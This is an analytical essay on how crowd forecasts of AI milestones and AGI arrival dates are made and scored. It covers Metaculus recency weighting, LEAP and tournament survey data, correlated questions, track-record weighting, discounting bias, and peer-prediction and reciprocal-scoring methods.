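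Another LEAP forecast was nearly reached before its survey ended. METR, a research organization, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median year-end forecast of 3 hours.

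### Why the resolved questions count for less than their number

All these misses were in the same direction, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses. If AI progresses faster than people expect, models will beat the forecasts on programming, mathematics and reading together. The direction of the misses can also change. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which predates Metaculus's 2023 analysis, drew on 259 questions and found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Correcting later forecasts for that optimism would probably have made them worse.

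Correlation between outcomes can have a large effect on a track record. Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance to each of 64 AI milestones, and 30% is right on average. If the outcomes are independent, usually between 12 and 27 milestones will happen. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the number could easily be anywhere from 0 to 39. The 64 questions then give about as much information as 9 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of independent forecasts, applied to questions instead of people.

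The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption. Metaculus's AI questions also cover laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields, some of which may have little to do with how capable the models become. But Metaculus assumed no correlation when it simulated how much luck could affect its score, and even then a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus warns in the same analysis that a mistake about something fundamental, such as access to hardware, could make forecasts of AGI's arrival wrong too, so luck probably makes scores vary more than the simulation suggests.

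There is even less data on individual forecasters. By 2023, 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts on the 64 binary questions, an average of about five each, including updates. Someone who was right on all five may just have guessed correctly that progress would be fast.

### Strong beliefs and self-selection

Averaging a large number of forecasts cancels out most scattered careless errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Suppose 1,800 people forecast the year of AGI, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 15 years and are on average five years too early. If every forecast counts equally, random error shifts the crowd's average by only about four months, but the five-year bias remains, and filtering out the careless forecasters wouldn't remove it.

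LEAP shows how much depends on who is in the crowd:

| Eighth LEAP wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI reaches eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

A crowd of superforecasters and a crowd drawn from the public would differ by nine years on the eight-hour question even if everyone in both had done their best. Metaculus doesn't choose its crowd, so we don't know which of these groups its AGI forecasters resemble. LEAP also has some self-selection, because its public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, though the institute reweights them to match the US population.

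The first two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. All three groups expected the record to at least double in about eight months. If it kept growing at the rate each group expected for 2026, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2027, but the groups' median answers for when that would happen were 2028, 2030 and 2037. Many panelists may expect progress to slow sharply, which would be a strong belief, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them, which would be low effort. The median respondent may also be a different person on each question. Researchers could check each panelist's pair of answers and written reasons without waiting for the questions to resolve, which would help tell these explanations apart.

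The evidence against simple copying is better for the experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the total variation in the experts' forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts. Each accounts for about half, as would happen if every expert's curve had a standard deviation of ten years and the centers of those curves also had a standard deviation of ten years. Heavy copying would have made the disagreement much smaller, as it seems to have done among the stock analysts.

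Forecaster counts on Metaculus suggest that many people come mainly for the headline question. About 1,900 people have forecast when general AI will arrive, but only 357 have forecast how long superintelligence will take after weak AGI, and only 35 have forecast economic growth five years after AGI. The page for Anthony's question also lets users suggest factors that could change the answer and vote on them. In October 2025, a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes, while serious entries on power grids and computing contracts had none. These votes aren't direct evidence about the forecasts, but the question clearly attracts some people who aren't there to do research.

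### How far people change their minds

Asking the same people again is useful only if strong beliefs can change. LEAP tested whether they do by asking panelists in the summer of 2025, and again about nine months later, to forecast AI's level in 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale ranks technologies by their impact on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

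Among people who answered both times, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level.

Some of the 74% counted as unmoved could have changed their minds considerably, because one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose substantially, from 38% to 53%. Oddly, 11% moved down by more than a level while the average rose. Some of them must have had reasons, but others may have forgotten their first answer or read the scale differently the second time. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which fits the finding that good forecasters update readily, but nobody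 will know until 2040 which group should have moved further.

### The newest 57 of 1,800 forecasts

Metaculus's recency weights have dramatic effects on a question as old and popular as the one on weakly general AI. If all 1,800 forecasts still stand, and if date questions use the same weights of e^√n as binary ones, the weights are as follows:

| Forecasts | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| The newest one | 1.2% |
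| The newest 57 | 50% |
| The newest 180 | 89% |
| The oldest 900 | 0.0003% |

The 57 people who forecast most recently, about 3% of the crowd, have as much combined weight as the other 1,743. If everybody gave a 30% chance to weakly general AI before 2029, and 57 people then raised their forecasts to 80%, the crowd forecast would rise to 55%. The median would move to a date before 2029 even though nobody else had changed their mind. The recent 27-month shift on the general AI question could therefore reflect a change of opinion among 1,900 people or among about 60.

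Even if everyone forecast independently, the crowd of 1,800 would be only as precise as about 164 equally weighted forecasts. The random error in the earlier example would grow from about 4 months to 14. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for a more current forecast on a subject that changes every month, provided that the newest forecasters are well informed.

Newcomers alone could fill the 57 most influential places in the crowd. The question had 1,674 forecasters on 31 August 2025 and about 1,800 in October 2026, so at least 75 people joined in those 14 months, allowing for rounding. Someone who enters a quick forecast after seeing a headline and never returns has about 20 times the influence of an average member of the crowd, until newer forecasts push theirs down the list.

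Automatic withdrawal has almost no effect here, because Metaculus's default of 10% of a question's lifetime is 18 years. A forecast from January 2020 will stand until about January 2038, more than ten years after the crowd's median date. To make an AGI forecast lapse after one year, a forecaster would have to change the default to about 0.56%. At that setting, a forecast on a one-month question would lapse after four hours.

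Having forecasts expire after a fixed year or two would suit these questions better than using a percentage of each question's lifetime, but it would make the crowd forecast depend even more on the most recent forecasters. If 900 of the 1,800 forecasts expired, the 40 most recent forecasters would hold half the weight, instead of the 57 most recent.

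## Whether accuracy on other questions should count on AI milestones

Since so few AI questions have resolved, a platform could judge its forecasters by their accuracy on other questions. Scott Alexander suggested something like this in *Mantic Monday*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, after a reader asked how a prediction market could work for events 50 or 100 years away. Metaculus records who has been right about recent events, so it could ask the most accurate people what they think about distant ones. Alexander wrote that the idea "isn't perfect, but it might be better than nothing."

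The idea depends on four assumptions:

1. A record of resolved forecasts shows who is more skilled.
2. Skill in other subjects carries over to AI.
3. Skill at forecasting the next few months carries over to the next few decades.
4. If giving skilled people more weight changes the crowd forecast, it does so because they understand the question better, and not because they happen to share an opinion.

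Choosing forecasters by their records can also select people who copy the Community Prediction, since copiers can have excellent records. If many of those selected copy it on the distant question too, their combined answer will be close to the existing Community Prediction.

### How many questions it takes to recognize a better forecaster

There is good evidence that forecasters' track records measure skill when enough questions resolve. AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year of the Good Judgment Project and their accuracy in the next. The project chose its superforecasters by their rank at the end of a season. A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

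Forecasters' records are easiest to compare when they have answered the same questions. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that part of everyone's error comes from the uncertainty of the events themselves. That part is the same for everyone who answered the same questions, so subtracting one person's score from another's removes it.

Luck still affects scores over many questions, though. In an example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. If 100 such people entered a 100-question tournament, about 16 would beat the perfect forecaster. This kind of luck is why *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) questions whether doing well in a tournament is strong evidence of ability.

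Comparing a good forecaster with an average one is more useful for a platform. Suppose Nora's probabilities are always 10 points away from the true ones and Omar's are always 20 points away, each in a random direction. (These and the following values are illustrative.) Nora's Brier score is better by an average of d = 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 per question.

The difference also varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 2√(p(1 − p)) times the typical distance between their forecasts. That distance is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 22 points. If the events have true probabilities of around 28% or 72%, the standard deviation s is about 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting Nora's advantage at the usual 5% significance level, we need

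n = (2.8 × s / d)² = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 350 questions.

With five questions, Nora would be ahead of Omar only 63% of the time. The average person had made about five forecasts on Metaculus's resolved AI questions by 2023.

This calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated. On AI questions, Omar might consistently expect more progress than Nora, so a year of fast progress would make him look good on nearly every question at once. Suppose that, as a result, the differences between their scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for the effective number of independent forecasts, applied to questions, then gives the following:

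| Resolved questions | Chance that Nora is ahead, unrelated questions | Equivalent independent questions at a correlation of 0.1 | Chance that Nora is ahead at a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 5.3 | 63% |
| 64 | 88% | 8.8 | 67% |
| 100 | 93% | 9.2 | 68% |
| 350 | over 99% | 9.7 | 68% |

With correlated questions, no amount of additional data raises Nora's chance of being ahead above 68%. The real limit may be higher, because the table assumes that questions resolving years apart are as closely related as questions resolving in the same month. If AI progresses quickly in some years and slowly in others, a long record would be more informative than the table indicates.

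A platform can avoid the problem by using forecasters' records on elections, wars and economics, where hundreds of less closely related questions resolve. But then it has to assume that skill in those subjects carries over to AI.

### From other subjects to AI

One reason to expect skill to carry over is that good forecasters seem to share some general abilities. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates (how often similar events happen) and Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability correctly in light of evidence) both predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence. Both abilities should help on AI questions, at least those with a sensible base rate to start from.

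The most direct test is the follow-up to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

Over all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On AI, however, the experts did better. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

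| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had earned their title in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Weighting the 2022 forecasts by those records would therefore have made the AI forecasts worse.

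That counts against the second assumption, but only weakly, because there are just four outcomes and they are related. The experts may also have done better on AI because experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, rather than because they knew more about AI. The same tendency could explain the results on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

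Even within AI, accuracy may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes an AI Digest survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on benchmarks might therefore not improve a crowd's forecasts of AI revenue.

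### From a few years to many decades

The 2022 tournament also asked about events as far off as 2100, so the follow-up could compare participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their long-term forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their accuracy would therefore have changed the group's risk estimates little.

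The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Selecting people by their success in earlier geopolitical tournaments would therefore have given a much lower estimate, while selecting them by the newer record would have left the original estimate roughly unchanged. The scores don't show which record is the better guide to the year 2100.

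Lack of discussion doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions. Scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which hides any real relationship. The participants were also similar in accuracy, so there was little difference in skill to compare. Educated members of the public who answered questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Including them might have revealed a relationship between accuracy and long-term views, but that wouldn't show whose long-term views were right.

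More worryingly, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually expects little to change would earn a good record on such questions without understanding them. The same habit could seriously distort their forecasts of when AI will do something unprecedented.

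LEAP has since produced similar evidence. Its public panelists expected slower progress than its experts. For example, the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of American work hours by 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. To see whether low effort or poor comprehension could explain the gap, Murphy and colleagues took members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies and checked whether the more accurate ones gave different answers about AI.

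The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27, and their direction depended on the question. More accurate people expected less progress in AI-discovered drugs, self-driving taxis and famous unsolved mathematics problems, but more growth in AI investment and AI companionship. Weighting by accuracy would slightly lower some forecasts and raise others. This is evidence that carelessness wasn't pushing all the public's forecasts in the same direction. It doesn't show that weighting would improve the forecasts, because the researchers compared forecasts with one another and not with outcomes.

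Choosing superforecasters over experts would have made little difference to LEAP's AGI dates either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median year was three years earlier than the experts'.

Other good forecasters may disagree much more. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gave very different answers about AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the discrepancy suggested a large disagreement, though the two groups' questions were hard to compare. The commenter favored Samotsvety, guessing that its members had thought about AI for longer and had more technical expertise. These may be good reasons, but they are not based on a record of accuracy.

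### An early camp, a late camp and twenty copiers

Suppose 100 people forecast when AGI will arrive, and the crowd forecast is a plain median. An early camp gives dates spread evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2032, and a late camp gives dates spread evenly from the start of 2045 to the start of 2065. Another 20 people joined when the displayed median was the start of 2031 and copied it.

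The effect of removing the copiers depends on the sizes of the camps:

| Forecasts included | 45 early, 35 late | 38 early, 42 late |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2031 | 2031 |
| Everyone except the copiers | 2031 | 2045 |
| Only forecasts more than two years from the displayed median | 2051 | 2052 |

Removing the copiers moves the median by about seven months when the early camp has 45 people, but by nearly 15 years when it has 38, because the late camp is then the majority and hardly anybody has entered a date between the camps. We can infer from the larger shift that the copies had hidden a change of majority, but we can't infer which camp is right from the size of either shift.

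A near-median filter does worse because it removes most of the early camp along with the copiers. The early camp's dates are close together and near the displayed median. The late camp's dates are all far from it, so all its members remain. In the first column, the filter moves the median to 2051, even though most of the independent forecasters belong to the early camp.

Metaculus averages probability curves that each spread their probability over many years, so the median of the averaged curve would usually move more smoothly than in this example. But it can still move a long way when little probability lies between the camps.

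Contribution weights handle the copiers correctly, but luck may then determine which camp gets the weight. Suppose the crowd with 45 early and 35 late forecasters has also forecast whether AI will reach each of ten benchmark targets this year. The early camp says 70% for each, the late camp says 30%, and the copiers enter the crowd's mean without them, 52.5%. If six targets are reached, everyone in the early camp has a positive contribution and everyone in the late camp a negative one, but if only five are reached, the signs are reversed. The copiers' contribution is zero in both cases.

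If AI reaches six of the ten targets, the contribution-weighted model uses only the early camp's forecasts, and the median is 2030. If AI reaches five, the model uses only the late camp's forecasts, and the median is 2055. A single benchmark result therefore changes the forecast by 25 years. The ten targets probably depend on the same underlying progress, so even ten results are weak evidence.

Real camps may be much harder to tell apart than these two. In the AI Digest's survey, people predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about half said by 2030. Those people averaged −0.014 on the five benchmark questions, while people who expected such machines later averaged +0.059 (higher is better). The gap is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it is consistent with chance (p = 0.39).

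Even a statistically significant gap would have been hard to interpret. The test accounts for chance in who took the survey, but not in how the benchmarks turned out. Everyone forecast the same five benchmarks, which Epoch AI says are quite correlated, perhaps because they measure one underlying capability, so another year's results could favor the other group.

The camps may also disagree about how much benchmarks show about AI's ability to do real jobs, and benchmark results can't settle that. Some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect fast progress on benchmarks but still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks show little about that ability. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two people who differ in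 this way could make identical, perfectly accurate benchmark forecasts for years and still disagree about AGI, so their records would be no reason to prefer either.

### The case for giving records some weight

Equal weights aren't neutral, because on an open platform they let the outcome depend on who happened to join, including people who came for a popular question and have never forecast on anything else. Atanasov and Himmelstein point to research suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the formula that combines their forecasts. Nobody has shown either that this holds for AGI or that skill is irrelevant there, but the large gap between the public and the tournament's participants suggests that some people's forecasts deserve less weight.

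The platform can also use a track record without being sure who is better. If we knew that Nora's errors were half as large as Omar's, and the errors were independent, the best weights would be 80% for her and 20% for him. If we know only that she is ahead on a set of correlated AI questions, there is a 68% chance that she is the better forecaster, so her weight should be 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%. If Omar says 2030 and Nora says 2050, the weighted average is 2042, compared with 2040 under equal weights.

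A two-year change seems a reasonable response to such weak evidence. In the example, the contribution-weighted model moved the forecast by 25 years because it gave no weight to anyone with a negative contribution. Shrinking the weights towards equality would prevent most of that shift, but it would also limit the gain if short-term skill turns out to predict accuracy on long-term questions very well.

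The case for weighting forecasters by their records is stronger for AI milestones only a year or two away, because forecasters can rely on current trends and the platform soon finds out whether the weights helped. For longer horizons, the next evidence will come in 2030, when more of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, favoring it by only 99 to 91.

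## Whether incentives and blind forecasts work when answers are years away

Track records are a weak guide to who is right about distant AI milestones, so a platform might do better to improve the forecasts themselves. Hiding the crowd forecast and rewarding accuracy can both help on questions that resolve within months, but they are much less effective when questions stay open for decades, as those about AGI can.

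### Repeated blind rounds

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI can stay open until 2200. Hiding the crowd forecast for the first three days would have ended in January 2020, so anyone who joined later could have seen it before making their own forecast.

A platform could instead hold a week-long blind round every few months, hiding the crowd forecast and asking everyone for a new forecast. It would calculate a new crowd forecast from those entries alone, with equal weights. Forgotten forecasts would drop out, and the newest 57 of 1,800 forecasters would no longer hold half the weight. If people could revise their entries after seeing the crowd forecast, as on Estimize, the platform would also learn who regularly gives up their own view for the crowd's.

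But people would still remember the last published forecast. Suppose 60 people research the date of AGI and 40 others enter the crowd's average from the previous round. News then moves the researchers' average from 2036 to 2031. The crowd's average is 2033 in the first round after the news, 2031.8 in the second, and 2031.3 in the third. Copying therefore delays the crowd forecast by a round or two, which matters little if rounds are quarterly but a lot if they are yearly.

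Even careful forecasters can't forget the published numbers, and they have read the same news and arguments as everyone else. Blind rounds would therefore work best on newly written questions, for which nobody has published a forecast. They would also count only the people who respond. If 300 of the 1,800 people respond, and enthusiasts are the most likely to do so, the result may be more independent but less representative. We can't tell from the Estimize experiments how much blind rounds would improve forecasts of AGI dates.

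### Why distant scores give little reason to work

In the earlier example, $10 worth of research was worthwhile for Mina under the Brier score only if the maximum payment was at least $250, assuming she was paid immediately. If she is paid in 20 years and discounts the future at 10% a year, the maximum has to be at least about $1,680.

Metaculus rewards forecasters mostly with points, and its AGI questions may offer very few. It usually averages a forecaster's score over a question's scheduled life. If it does so for the question on weakly general AI, the average covers 180 years, nearly all of which count as zero. Someone who began forecasting in October 2026 and stayed 50 points ahead of the others until the question resolved in September 2027 would earn about a quarter of a point.

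Prediction markets offer a partial solution, because traders can sell before the outcome is known. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone buys a contract on global warming by 2121 for 50 cents and sells it for 80 cents after ten warm years raise the price. This works only when information arrives gradually. It probably does for AI milestones, since new models come out every few months, but the profit from selling early depends on what other traders believe by then.

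Tying up money for decades is also expensive, even if the market invests it in the meantime. A stock index fund that grows 5% a year multiplies an investment by 131 over a century. By Alexander's calculation, correcting a 5% error in a market's price would raise that multiple to 138, whereas finding stocks that grow 6% a year would raise it to 339.

A weak reward gives forecasters less reason to work hard, but honest reporting can still be their best strategy. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper score stays proper when multiplied by a constant, such as a small probability that anyone will ever check the answer. This holds only if the constant is the same for every outcome, and on many AI questions it isn't. "Will AGI arrive before 2050?" can resolve Yes next year, but it can't resolve No until 2050.

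### Early payouts and early dates

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) works out what an impatient forecaster should do on such questions. In its example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three series. If she wins the second, the series ends and the forecaster gets paid. Bob can win the series only in the third game. A forecaster who prefers early payment cares more about scoring well if Alice wins quickly, and so should overstate her chances.

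Let p be the forecaster's true probability that Alice wins the series and q the probability that she wins it in the second game. If a payment after the second game is worth 1 + r times as much as one after the third, the best report under the Brier score is

(p + qr) / (1 + qr).

With evenly matched players, p is 75% and q is 50%. If r is 20%, the best report is 77%. When r or q is zero, the best report is the true probability.

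The same reasoning applies to questions about dates. Hoga and Lehmann prove that under the continuous ranked probability score, discounting shifts the best-paying probability curve towards earlier dates, and the log score has the same effect. Suppose someone thinks an AI milestone is equally likely at any time in the next 40 years:

| Yearly discount rate | Median of the best-paying forecast |
|---|---|
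| 0% | 20 years from now |
| 2% | 16 years |
| 5% | 11 years |
| 10% | 7 years |

The problem here comes from the timing of the payment. The score itself is proper, unlike the one used on Good Judgment's public site.

To see whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann classified 2,005 binary Metaculus questions by hand. They compared 775 fixed-date questions, such as whether Republicans would control the Senate after the 2022 election, with 798 variable-date questions on which the event could happen at any time before a deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge to Crimea before 2024. They compared each of 202 active forecasters' records on the two kinds of question, and weighted the forecasts to balance the topics. Their fitted lines give these average forecasts:

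| How often the events happened | Forecast, fixed-date questions | Forecast, variable-date questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

Forecasts on the fixed-date questions were close to the true frequencies, but those on the variable-date questions were too high, as the theory predicts. Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on variable-date questions and 0.002 on fixed-date ones.

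The evidence that forecasters overestimate the probability of these events is stronger than the evidence that impatience is the reason. For impatience to raise a forecast from 70% to 79%, forecasters would have to value a payoff when the event happens about 60% more than a payoff at the deadline. That is a large difference for forecasts with a median horizon of 118 days.

Hoga and Lehmann argue against a simple cognitive bias, citing 197 questions that could be settled early only if the event was ruled out, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as impatience would cause, but the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about competitions.

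But slow updating would also cause both patterns. The chance of a war before the deadline usually falls as months pass without one, so an old forecast becomes too high. A team's chance of winning the title rises with each round it survives, so an old forecast becomes too low. Forecasts that people neglected to update can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was about the same when the researchers used only each person's first forecast on a question. But a latecomer's first forecast could still copy an out-of-date crowd forecast. Looking only at forecasts from each question's first few days would help separate impatience from copying.

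For questions that ask when something will happen, either explanation suggests that forecasts may be too early. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect of impatience to grow with the horizon. But they tested only binary questions, most with short horizons, so nobody knows how many years, if any, to add to the crowd's AGI date. Other biases may make forecasts too late. Forecasters have recently expected AI to reach several benchmarks later than it did, and someone who thinks AGI would make money worthless has little reason to care about being paid after it arrives. Lehmann describes the same problem with bankruptcy, where an adviser who gets paid only if the firm survives has a reason to say the risk is zero.

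Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and prefer replacing variable dates with fixed ones. A platform could ask whether AGI will have arrived by 1 January 2030, 2035 and 2040, and withhold each score until that date even if AGI arrives sooner. Impatience would then reduce the value of a good score equally whether the answer was Yes or No. The 2040 question would still give people little reason to work on their forecasts now, and someone who correctly predicted an early date in public would still become famous early.

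The other three remedies are harder to apply. Increasing later rewards to offset impatience requires knowing how impatient each person is. Correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing how much people distorted them. Abolishing rewards also removes the incentive for accuracy, and people would still care about their reputations.

### Payments that need no outcome

A platform can avoid the wait by paying people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Like the surprisingly popular method, it asks each person for an answer and a meta-prediction. The payment for the answer is

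ln(share of people who gave that answer / share that people predicted would give it).

A second payment rewards people for accurately predicting how others will answer. Suppose 100 people say whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Thirty say Yes, but the geometric mean of the group's predictions is that 20% will. Under the first payment, everyone who said Yes gets ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.41, and everyone who said No gets ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Under the second, someone who predicted 30% Yes loses nothing, and someone who predicted 10% loses 0.15.

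This rewards honesty if people treat their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who has found good reasons to expect AGI soon should guess that others have found them too, and should therefore expect Yes to be more common than the rest of the crowd predicts. The argument assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone would hold the same beliefs if they had seen the same evidence.

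Strong opposing beliefs about AI make the assumption of a common prior doubtful. Suppose Uma thinks AGI is far off and that hype has misled many other forecasters. She expects 45% of them to answer Yes, but thinks they will predict only 30% Yes answers. She therefore expects Yes to score ln(0.45/0.30) = +0.41 and No to score ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.24, so answering Yes looks better to her, even though she thinks it is wrong. With a common prior, she would have treated the Yes answers as a sign that others knew something. Because she attributes them to hype instead, her own No opinion no longer leads her to expect more No answers than others predict.

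Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this general kind and concludes that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business. There have been few good experiments, and most of the methods are so complicated that participants don't understand what earns them money. Paying people for matching answers is easy to explain, but gives them a reason to hide what they know. If two people get paid for labelling a photograph identically, one who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing only "lynx", because the other may not know the species.

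### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method, which divides people with strong forecasting records into two groups and pays each person for giving a forecast close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to estimate the truth.

In their first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score. Another competed to be closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table gives median errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better:

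| Reward based on | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes, and both groups did better than the control group. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, rewarding people for predicting the outcomes worked slightly better.

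This is good evidence that people will put effort into predicting a substitute they trust, but it doesn't fully test the method. As Lehmann points out, the two groups didn't predict each other. Participants predicted a panel of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be nearly right, and the superforecasters' own rewards depended on outcomes. On an AGI question, it would be years before anyone's reward could depend on the outcome.

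The second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. For the first four days, they couldn't see the crowd forecast or the message boards. The results suggest that people who predict each other well can still share a large error. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecast for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September.

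Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%. That is modest, but they were estimating the effects of policies with colleagues they had reason to respect, and people disagree more deeply about AGI.

Suppose Vera's research leads her to expect AGI in 2060, but she thinks the other group has fallen for hype and will have a median of 2032. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care about both the truth and the prize, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they expect from the others. If the prize matters three times as much to Vera as the truth, she enters 2039. If it matters nine times as much, she enters 2035. A larger prize is meant to increase effort, but when people disagree this much, it also moves their reports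 further from what they believe.

### The published median as an easy answer

Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to choose whatever answer they expect others to choose. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and get a prize only if all three agree. Whether they all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling, none of them gains by changing their answer alone.

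The researchers show that only the careful answer survives if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard and that careful people will reach the same answer. But this result relies on a prize that requires everyone to agree. In the version they recommend, the prize depends on the other team's median, which one hard worker can't change much. AGI forecasters also have an obvious date to agree on, the Metaculus median of November 2030. Suppose 30 people on a team of 50 enter that date and the other 20 do research and conclude 2040. The team's median is then November 2030, so to win the prize, anyone on the other team who expects this should enter November 2030 too, whatever their own research suggests.

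Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on if forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy. But a published median is easier to find than the most accurate answer, even if the platform hides the median for a week. Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to the discussion and having judges reward good written reasons. These measures would at least make copying more work.

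The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used how accurately participants predicted other people's forecasts as an early measure of skill. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

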